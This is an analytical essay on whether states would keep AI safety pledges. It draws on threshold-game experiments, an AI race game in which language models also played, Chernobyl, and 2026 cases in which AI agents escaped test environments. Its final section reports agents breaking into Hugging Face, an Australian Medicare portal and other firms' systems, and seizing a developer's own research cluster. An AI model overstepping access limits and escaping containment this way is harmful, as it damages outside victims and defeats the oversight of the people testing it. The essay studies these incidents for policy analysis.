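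At 90% risk, the players were in an assurance game. A player whose five partners had each given €20 would keep €20 by giving the same, but could expect to keep only €4 on average by giving nothing. A player whose partners gave nothing couldn't reach €120 alone. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that reused the 90% game, stresses that only about half of the original groups avoided disaster even at this risk. The groups that failed came close to the target. With only ten groups, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Still, the result fits the prediction that players in an assurance game won't always reach the good outcome.

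If one player in this game gave nothing, the other five could still reach the target by giving €24 each, which would leave each of them with €16 instead of an expected €4. An AI safety pledge doesn't allow this kind of rescue, because nobody can run a rival's safety tests for it. In the game, though, the chance of a rescue might tempt a player to hold back in the hope that the others will make up the difference.

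### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in that game knew exactly how much was enough, but governments don't know how much testing would keep an advanced AI system under control, or how capable a system must be before losing control of it would be a catastrophe.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predict a "dividing line" in how unsure players are about where the danger begins. Cooperation should succeed if they are only slightly unsure and fail if they are very unsure. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell describe how Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction.

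Groups of ten people played a single round. Each player started with €31, of which €11 was for buying poker chips. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150. The group reaches it if each player spends €6 on ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. A player who buys nothing while the other nine keep to this plan saves €6, but loses €0.75 in chip payments and another €15 because the group falls short. So it pays to contribute if the others do. If nobody else buys any chips, one player can't reach 150 alone, so buying is pointless. Barrett and Dannenberg call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of an assurance game.

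If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the chip payment, so nobody would pay €1 for an expensive chip. But the same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which all ten players would be better off if everyone bought more.

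If the range is narrow enough, players again have a selfish reason to buy chips. When the range runs from 145 to 155, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. With these payments, the selfish reason disappears once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

| Where the threshold lies | Value to the buyer of one more chip in that range | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
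|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Each row is again based on ten groups, so the difference between 80% and 40% could be luck, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between 80% and several consecutive results of 0%.

In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups almost always avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Two governments may therefore be able to keep a pledge even if they disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about how much testing is enough looks more harmful. A government that knew the minimum would risk catastrophe by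 skipping the last necessary test, whereas one that did not know it could tell itself that skipping one test would add very little danger.

Promises also became less reliable. Before buying chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged their own contribution, neither of which was binding. In experiments with a known threshold, players' proposals, pledges and contributions matched closely. When the threshold was unknown, players pledged less than they had proposed and then gave less than they had pledged. The one-round games are the closest of these experiments to secret cheating on an AI safety pledge, because nobody could see a broken pledge until it was too late to respond.

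### Later tests of the uncertainty effect

Real governments can watch each other and adjust, so Hurlstone, White and Newell repeated the test over ten rounds. They recruited 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six, and each player started with $40. A group that missed its threshold lost 90% of its remaining money for certain. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

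Uncertainty again reduced cooperation. Halfway through, some of the groups facing uncertainty received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 made no difference, but narrowing it to $108–$132 more than doubled the success rate, although Hurlstone and colleagues caution that this improvement was not statistically reliable. Better research on where AI becomes dangerous might therefore do little to help a pledge succeed until its estimates are very precise.

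A much larger experiment by the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, complicates this. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* put 750 people into groups of five, with 25 groups for each version of the game and 40 tokens for each player. When the threshold was 100 tokens, half of everything the group had, groups gave about as much when they knew only that it lay between 50 and 150 as when they knew it exactly. Purely selfish players in the uncertain groups would have given about 66 tokens per group. The actual amount was closer to 119, which would have been best for the group as a whole.

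When the average threshold rose to 150 tokens, three quarters of the group's money, uncertainty about the threshold did reduce contributions. So an unknown threshold may do the most damage when safety is expensive. For an AI pledge, this would be another reason to keep the tests cheap and quick.

In the larger experiment, an unknown threshold could still lead to disaster even when people cooperated. A group that gave 119 tokens towards a threshold between 50 and 150 would have about a 30% chance of disaster. At the higher level, the best total for the group was about 144 tokens, which would leave a 56% chance of disaster with a threshold between 100 and 200.

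All of these players knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments treated uncertainty as a known probability distribution, as in a lottery. No government has such a distribution for AI. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty also reduced cooperation in an experiment where players didn't know the odds.

### A race in which only the winner can suffer a setback

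None of the climate games offers a prize for getting ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, pairs of players act as companies racing to develop a technology. The game builds on the race model by Han and colleagues described earlier. The experimenters recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and 340 of them finished.

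Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points, as follows.

| Points for the player in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Players therefore earned 1.4 more points by choosing Unsafe, whatever their rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

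A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% risk. One player's setback did not harm the other.

The experimenters recorded in advance a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were not. In a 10% version added later, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

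| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices predicted by the evolutionary model | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The predictions in *Humans Are More Diverse* come from a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. They fit badly because the model predicts that behaviour will flip as the risk rises from 60% to 90%, while people hardly reacted. A version of the model with far more random behaviour fits better. People chose Unsafe a little over half the time in every version of the game, so some of them may have been trying things out. If governments were equally insensitive, a rise in the danger from 60% to 90% would do little to strengthen a pledge.

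The rival's previous choice was a better predictor of what people did. In the simpler of the main analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. Players who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. The amount of risk people took in a separate gambling task before the race made no detectable difference.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect only just reached statistical significance. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed, and leaders were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experimenters found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed,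 and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. In their preplanned analysis, the effects of the rival's last choice and of the players' positions both narrowly missed significance.

The rules also gave a player who expected to lose a good reason to choose Unsafe. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so the extra 1.4 points carried no risk for them. The laggard in the Leuven model has a similar advantage. An experiment in which a loser's unsafe choices could still cause a disaster would better test whether falling behind makes people reckless.

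Language models have played the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) compares seven of them with the human players over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% and 33% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. In the models given a full range of personas, changing the persona from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models kept track of the race. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a round changed the state of play. These results are therefore poor evidence of how governments would behave, or even of how the same models would behave under another prompt.

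### A shared loss and a race in one game

None of these experiments combines a race with a shared disaster. The climate games put everyone's money at risk but give nobody a lead worth cheating for. The AI game offers a valuable lead, but a setback ruins only the player who took the risk. The experimenters call this a limitation because many real safety failures also harm other people.

The AI game would need only one new rule, under which either player's setback wipes out both players' earnings. As with shared harm in the model by Han and colleagues, this would not change a player's best reply. In the 60% version, over a race of average length, a player who always chose Unsafe against a safe rival would still expect about 49 points, while the rival's expected earnings would drop from 5.4 points to about 2.2. So if people became more careful under the new rule, their own expected earnings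 would not explain it, and they would probably be holding back to spare the other player.

One could also add a race to the climate game. Suppose that, in the 90% version, a player who gives nothing while the other five give €20 each wins a prize. If the winner keeps the prize whatever happens, cheating pays when the prize is above €16. If the disaster can destroy the prize too, cheating pays only when the prize is above €160. A government that expects its lead to survive a catastrophe is much harder to deter than one that expects to lose it along with everything else. No experiment described here tests whether people respond to this difference.

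### From players to governments

The players were mostly students or people recruited online, and they had little to lose. In the AI race, 100 points were worth £2, so choosing Unsafe earned about three pence more per round, and the bonus could not exceed £5. The climate players risked larger sums, but the experimenters had just given them the money, so they could recover from any loss.

Low stakes alone don't necessarily make the results misleading. If every payoff in a game became a million times larger, the best replies would stay the same, but people might feel differently about the payoffs. A leader who would gamble with £2 might be far more careful with a country, or might be less willing to accept defeat. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

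Governments also decide differently from individuals. They have advisers, domestic rivals and voters to consider, and they have months to think, whereas players in the AI race had two minutes per choice. This should make governments less prone to the confusion that may explain some of the Unsafe choices, but it also gives officials who want to win a chance to argue that the danger is small.

The repeated games make trust easier than it would be between rival states. Players in the Australian games saw what everyone had given, and players in the AI race game saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. A state that secretly skips its tests shows its rival none of this. If people mostly copy what they see, as the AI race game suggests, a rival's hidden cheating won't provoke them into cheating too, but they also won't be reassured by honesty they can't see.

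The comparisons within each experiment apply to governments better than the success rates do. Half of Milinski's groups cooperated when the risk was 90%, but that is no reason to expect two governments facing the same risk to cooperate half the time. Still, many of those groups failed even though the players knew the danger, had a strong selfish reason to avoid it and could cooperate without giving up a lead. It would be surprising if governments found cooperation easier under worse conditions.

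## Chernobyl: an unsafe system that hurt its owner and its neighbours

The players in those experiments knew the odds and risked only small sums of money. The Soviet Union risked far more at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. No pledge was involved, so nobody was cheating a rival, but the Soviet state owned the reactor and couldn't escape the damage if it failed. If that danger is enough to make an owner careful, Soviet officials should have repaired the reactor's known faults in time.

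The main official account of the causes is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and usually called INSAG-7 after the group of expert advisers who wrote it. It reprints a 1991 report by a commission that the Soviet nuclear regulator set up.

### A known fault

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows past the fuel and boils. The water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going, and steam absorbs fewer. In an RBMK with well-used fuel, more steam therefore sped up the reaction, which made more heat and more steam.

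The second weakness was in the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In an emergency, all the raised rods were supposed to drop into the core. But most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised there was water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

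Both weaknesses were linked to saving money or keeping up production. The Soviet commission traced the steam problem to the designers wanting to get more energy from each load of fuel. It also found that they had designed the emergency system around keeping the electricity supply steady, though its proper job was to keep the reactor safe.

| Year | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | An accident at Leningrad's first RBMK released radioactivity | A ministry commission called for work on a faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one |
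| 1977 | The chief designer proposed that an emergency signal should also insert the reactor's short rods, which entered from below and until then only evened out its power | Most RBMK plants, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, did not adopt the proposal |
| 1982 | Fuel failed in Chernobyl's Unit 1 | Very limited changes, at most |
| 1983 | Start-up tests showed that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction | The chief designer promised changes and did not make them |

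The 1983 tests took place at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The institute in charge of the RBMK's science warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The IAEA's advisers say the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the finding, but that many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

### The night of the test

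The explosion happened during a test of a safety measure. A plant's cooling pumps still need electricity if it loses its outside power supply. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could provide enough while it spun to a stop. The commission thought the plant should have tested this before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983.

The operators planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts of heat. Its power dropped to 30 megawatts, for reasons that are still unclear, and they could bring it back only to about 200. By then they had raised almost all the control rods. They changed the plan on the spot and went ahead with the test. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was driving slowed too, so less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam. Then the emergency shutdown sent the rods down from their highest positions, and a surge of power destroyed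 the reactor.

The IAEA's advisers aren't sure what started the surge, but they think the rods probably played a decisive part. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed some of their physics in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*, rejecting the idea that water had begun to boil at the very bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. These doubts hardly matter for deterrence, because the fault in the rods was real and the reactor's designers had known about it for more than two years.

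### Where the damage fell

Two workers died from the explosion and 28 more from acute radiation sickness within a few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The later toll is much less certain. The World Health Organization's *Chernobyl* (2005) projects up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation.

*Chernobyl's Legacy*, by the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, puts the economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades. The authorities moved more than 330,000 people out of their homes. They also took 784,320 hectares of farmland out of use and stopped timber production on another 694,200 hectares, a combined area slightly larger than Northern Ireland. In 1991 Belarus spent 22.3% of its national budget on dealing with the consequences of the accident.

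Belarus has estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion. The Belarusian news agency Pozirk, in *Management Academy assesses damage from Chernobyl accident at $235 billion*, reports that this is 32 times the republic's 1985 budget. Any such estimate is rough because Soviet prices were not market prices and exchange rates swung wildly in the 1990s.

Fallout also reached much of the rest of Europe. More than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe received over 37,000 becquerels of radioactive caesium per square metre, the level at which Soviet authorities classed land as contaminated. Just over 70% of that area was in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. The Soviet Union's share of the total damage was probably even higher, because the heaviest fallout landed there. The Chernobyl Forum mentions economic losses in Scandinavia, and Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until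 2012.

The accident also hurt nuclear industries abroad. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. An Italian operator could have followed every safety rule and still lost its business because of an accident in another country. Western nuclear experts tried to reassure the public by pointing out how different their reactors were. According to *Nuclear Engineering International*, they also endorsed the Soviet investigators' emphasis on human error.

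### Why the loss did not deter

In the pledge example, a state keeps its pledge if its own share of the expected damage exceeds its gain from cheating. The Soviet share of the damage was very large, and the gain was some cheaper electricity. But the expected damage also depends on how likely officials think an accident is. Suppose Soviet officials had known that an accident would cost $235 billion, counting only the Belarusian estimate. If they put the chance at 1%, the expected loss was $2.35 billion, enough to justify a lot of repairs. If they put it at one in a million, the expected loss was $235,000, and almost no repair was worth making.

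The prospect of harm can therefore deter only people who foresee it and believe it. The Soviet commission assumes that the designers knew about the faults but didn't see that these could lead to disaster, because they never worked out how bad the consequences could be. The operators knew even less. Officials blamed the Leningrad accident on a manufacturing defect, and staff at Chernobyl never learned its real causes. They thought they had to keep some rods in the core to spread the power evenly, and didn't know that raising too many could make the reactor unstable.

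The people who make the decisions must also be accountable for the damage. The ministry responsible for the RBMK's design had no reason to count damage to farmland in Belarus as its own loss. Until 1984 it also contained the committee that was supposed to supervise nuclear safety. The IAEA's advisers describe a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. After the accident, a Soviet court sent the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to prison, but it tried none of the designers.

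So treating the Soviet Union as one player with one set of losses is misleading. Belarus, then a Soviet republic, suffered some of the worst damage but did not control the reactor. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus became a separate country from Russia and Ukraine, so damage that had counted as the reactor owner's own in 1986 now counted as damage to a neighbour.

The known facts fit ignorance and neglect better than a deliberate gamble by Soviet leaders who understood the danger. The repairs were feasible, as the next few weeks would show, and they cost very little compared with a disaster. A gamble would have made sense only if the leaders thought the chance of disaster was tiny, and then they would still have misjudged the danger.

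One accident can't show how often fear of loss makes owners careful, though. Chernobyl is famous because precautions failed there. By the 1970s, many other reactor owners who also faced terrible losses had built strong containment shells around their reactors. Chernobyl proves that the threat of a huge loss doesn't always make an owner careful enough, but not that it makes no difference.

### Did the accident change behaviour?

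Someone who believes in deterrence can reply, with good evidence, that the Soviet Union did become careful once it had seen the damage. Within a month and a half, the authorities announced the main technical changes to the remaining RBMKs. They put extra neutron absorbers in the cores and required operators to keep at least 30 rods, or their equivalent, inserted, up from 15. Engineers later cut the ordinary rods' insertion time from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate emergency system that worked in under 2.5 seconds.

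The commission points out that engineers had proposed many of these changes before the accident. Since the technology was already available, the accident most plausibly changed how seriously officials took the danger.

This evidence has weaknesses, because the IAEA's advisers relied on Soviet officials' accounts of many of the repairs, and in 1991 the commission described some of the work as only partly finished. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. Western analysts worked out that the rods might have made the accident worse, and Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. A state may repair a fault and still hide it from its neighbours, who might have a similar one.

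Countries seem to learn less from other countries' accidents than from their own. The United States made extensive changes after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Soviet Union acted only after its own disaster at Chernobyl in 1986. According to the foreword to the IAEA report, it had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island by then.

### What exposed neighbours did

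Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had said anything in public. Later that year, governments agreed on two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on mutual assistance.

Nuclear plant operators also had a reason to act, since an accident anywhere could turn voters against all of them. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members send engineers to review each other's plants, and the findings stay confidential. This lets a company admit a weakness without alarming its customers, but it also means the public can't use the findings to press for repairs.

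Governments then adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It had 98 parties by December 2025, according to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Each party must report on the safety of its civil nuclear power plants, answer questions from the others, and attend a review meeting at least every three years.

The treaty (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*) addresses several of the failures at Chernobyl. A party must keep its nuclear regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must share information for emergency planning with neighbours that an accident might affect. If it can't bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to shut it down, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when deciding how soon.

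A party that ignores these obligations faces few consequences. States that disagree about what the treaty requires must consult each other, and debates at review meetings are confidential. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verification. These weak terms were partly deliberate. In 1993, while the treaty was still a draft, the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported in *Nuclear Safety* that the treaty's designers wanted broad support, especially from countries with Soviet-designed reactors that lacked basic safety features. Those countries might have refused to sign a stricter treaty.

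It is hard to tell how well the approach works. The IAEA says the treaty has made nuclear power safer, but its reasons are mostly about the process, such as the value of writing a national report and hearing about good practice elsewhere. When GAO surveyed the parties for a 2010 report, also titled *Nuclear Safety*, half of those that replied said the lack of performance measures in the national reports made the treaty less useful.

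A treaty without penalties makes sense if its parties already want safe reactors and mainly lack knowledge or money. Their situation is then close to a harmony game, in which each party does best by complying, whatever the others do. Peer review can help a government find a danger it has overlooked. It does much less to stop a government that understands the danger and expects to gain by accepting it, as a state tempted by a lead in AI would.

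### Paying for a rival's safety

From 1993, Western governments also financed safety work on Soviet-designed reactors through a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The European Union made Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agree to close their riskiest reactors as a condition of joining, and helped pay for the closures. Ukraine shut the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, after Western governments offered financial help in a 1995 agreement.

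Helping the owner pay for a safety repair can be in the neighbours' own interest. Suppose a repair costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost the owner $60 billion and its neighbours $50 billion. The repair saves the owner $600 million on average, so the owner won't pay for it alone. It also saves the neighbours $500 million on average. If they contribute $450 million, the owner pays $550 million, and each side comes out $50 million ahead on average.

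That only works if the owner believes in the danger. If the owner thinks the repair lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it sees a benefit of only $60 million and will want more than $940 million from its neighbours, who would do better to keep their money. It may then be cheaper to convince the owner of the danger first.

The same reasoning applies to an AI safety pledge. In the pledge example at p = 0.1, a state gains 8 by cheating on an honest rival, and the rival loses 20. If the rival paid the state between 8 and 20 to keep the pledge, both would be better off than if the state cheated, provided the rival could check that the tests had taken place. But a state that expected such payments would have a reason to look careless, and it might spend the money on getting ahead.

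By the time most of the Western money arrived, the Cold War was over and the recipients were no longer enemies. Jeffrey Ding's study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* discusses a better test, the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about nuclear weapon locks in the early 1960s. The locks, known as permissive action links, stop people from using a weapon without the right code. The United States gained from any Soviet lock that prevented an unauthorised launch, and sharing the basic idea gave away little of military value. Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to share because experts from both sides have to work closely together and may reveal secrets.

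AI safety methods probably vary in the same way. A state could describe a useful test to its rival at little risk, but helping the rival run it might mean seeing the rival's system or revealing how its own system works. Some methods that make a system easier to control also make it more useful, so sharing them might help the rival catch up faster. According to the foreword to the IAEA report, foreign help can achieve only a fraction of what a country has to do for itself.

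### How far the comparison goes

Fallout generally weakens with distance, which is why so much of Chernobyl's damage fell on the reactor's owner, the Soviet Union. A harmful AI program that spreads over computer networks could do as much damage on the other side of the world as at home. The state that released it might then bear a smaller share of the harm than the Soviet Union did, and so have less reason to be careful.

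An unsafe reactor also offered the Soviet Union only cheaper power, not a decisive lead over the United States. A government that thinks it is about to win an AI race has far more to gain by ignoring a warning, and its officials have more reason to persuade themselves that the warning is wrong. Today's leaders would find it harder to claim ignorance, though, because heads of AI companies discuss the dangers of AI in public, whereas only a fairly small circle of Soviet specialists knew the dangers of the RBMK.

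The Soviet Union could repair its other RBMKs after 1986 because the damage was limited enough to leave engineers to do the work and a government to order it. A loss of control over AI that destroyed both states would leave nobody to learn from it. A safety pledge would therefore have to hold before the first such disaster, while officials could still tell themselves, as many in the Soviet nuclear industry did, that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

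## The AI agent breaches of 2026: who bore the harm

In 2026, several American companies had accidents with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction. The agents entered other people's computer systems without permission, usually while their developers were testing them. Most of the direct damage fell on outsiders, whereas most of the damage from Chernobyl fell on the state that owned the reactor.

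No pledge between states covered these tests, so the breaches were accidents, not proven cases of cheating. They still offer some evidence about the share of the harm that falls on the cheater, which the original pledge example sets at 100%.

### Hugging Face and other online services

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its services' passwords and keys. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace the stolen keys and bring in outside investigators.

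The agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset, as OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They made smaller intrusions into other services. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the attack.

OpenAI was a victim too. Before the attack, the agents had disabled one of its internal software services, and afterwards they gained full control of a cluster of its research computers. Its products and customer data were unaffected.

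The response probably set OpenAI back more than the damage did. OpenAI locked away the research prototype that had done most of the harm, paused part of the training of models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run. It also moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. It had never meant to release the prototype, so it did not lose a product.

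Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took control of the research cluster on 19 July, so the public account of that takeover comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

### The Australian Medicare portal

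On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

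The Australian government had to investigate the breach, review its own procedures and plan to move the portal's data to a safer platform. It also learned of the breach weeks after OpenAI did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

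OpenAI has apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. It may not have to do much more. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the agent broke no current Australian law, the police have opened no investigation, and nobody expects OpenAI to face legal consequences.

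### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does not name the organisations or their countries. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

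In the most serious case, Claude took passwords and keys and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used to get further into its systems. In the third case, Claude broke into a company's web application, then realized the target was real and stopped.

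Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the breaches. It also temporarily halted some AI training, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary for the OECD's incident monitor.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by Irregular, the Israeli security firm that also ran the test environments in Anthropic's three cases. Google confirmed this only after a newspaper reported it in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google says Gemini stopped in each case and did not harm the companies.

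Meta has disclosed a similar case linked to an Irregular test. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Meta's statement that its AI did not escape a secure environment or carry out an advanced attack. The article doesn't identify a victim, any damage or any cost to Meta. It also mentions a fourth Anthropic incident, which the company disclosed after one of its researchers resigned over safety.

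| Developer | Victim and country | Who found the breach | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July) | Hugging Face, United States | Hugging Face, within days | Damage to its own research systems, delayed training |
| OpenAI (June) | Medicare portal, Australia | OpenAI, within about eight weeks | An apology and a task force |
| Anthropic (April to July) | Three organisations, countries not public | Anthropic, in late July | A halt to security tests and some training |
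| Google (May) | Three companies, countries not public | Irregular alerted the developers in late July | Changes to testing |

### A company's loss and a country's loss

A safety pledge binds states, and a state can bear a much larger share of the harm than the developer does. Most of the direct damage from the Hugging Face breach fell outside OpenAI, but Hugging Face's losses were still American losses. If the United States had promised China to contain its AI systems, it would have had a selfish reason to prevent that breach. It would have had much less reason to prevent the Medicare breach, where the damage was in Australia.

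A government that leaves safety decisions to its companies therefore gets the amount of caution that suits the companies. To change that, it has to make them pay for the harm they do to others, through liability, fines or regulation.

Much of the harm to the developers also came only because they were found out or disclosed the breaches themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything, and neither had the Australian government. Hugging Face did notice, but at first it couldn't tell whose model was responsible. A company that discovered such a breach and kept quiet might have avoided the apologies and the outside investigations. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that reporting these breaches is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting,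 create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

A state that had secretly skipped its promised tests would have another reason to keep quiet about a breach, because an investigation might expose the cheating. But silence would not protect it from all the harm. OpenAI's agents had taken over some of the company's own computers, and a cheating state in that position would want to regain control whether or not anyone else knew.

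All four developers are American, so we can't infer from their decisions to disclose what a Chinese developer would do, or what either government would do with a military system.

### What a smaller share does to a pledge

As before, complying is the best reply to an honest rival when s × pL > c + g, where s is the cheater's own share of the harm. If s falls from 1 to 0.4, the cheater loses only 40 in a catastrophe, and the threshold that p must exceed rises from 0.18 to 0.45.

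Suppose the state that causes a catastrophe loses 40, while the other state still loses 100. At p = 0.2, this changes the game.

| p = 0.2, s = 0.4 | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | −8, −8 | −38, 2 |
| A cheats | 2, −38 | −26.4, −26.4 |

With s = 1, a lone cheater got −10 and was better off complying. Now it gets 2, which is more than it would get by complying. Cheating is also the better response to a cheater, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma again.

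A rival's cheating still lowers the complier's payoff by 30. But the amount the complier loses by complying instead of cheating too rises from 2 to 11.6, and its own tests now mostly protect the other state.

| Cheater's own share s | Chance p above which there is no temptation to cheat an honest rival | Values of p at which complying is also the best reply to a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | About 23.5% to 76.5% |
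| 80% | 22.5% | About 34% to 66% |
| 60% | 30% | None |
| 40% | 45% | None |
| 20% | 90% | None |

If s is below 18%, even the certainty of catastrophe would not deter the cheater. At any s below 72%, no level of danger produces a harmony game, so a state that is sure its rival has cheated will always cheat too.

Using a value of s from the 2026 breaches in this formula would be a mistake. The breaches were minor accidents, and the formula describes a catastrophe, which could spread its damage very differently.

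### How severity changes who suffers

An intruder in an Australian statistics portal does no direct harm to anyone in the United States. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the cheater's own population and government, so s would be 1. It would also destroy any lead the cheater had gained. If the cheater in the pledge example kept its lead only if no catastrophe occurred, the threshold would fall from 0.18 to about 0.164.

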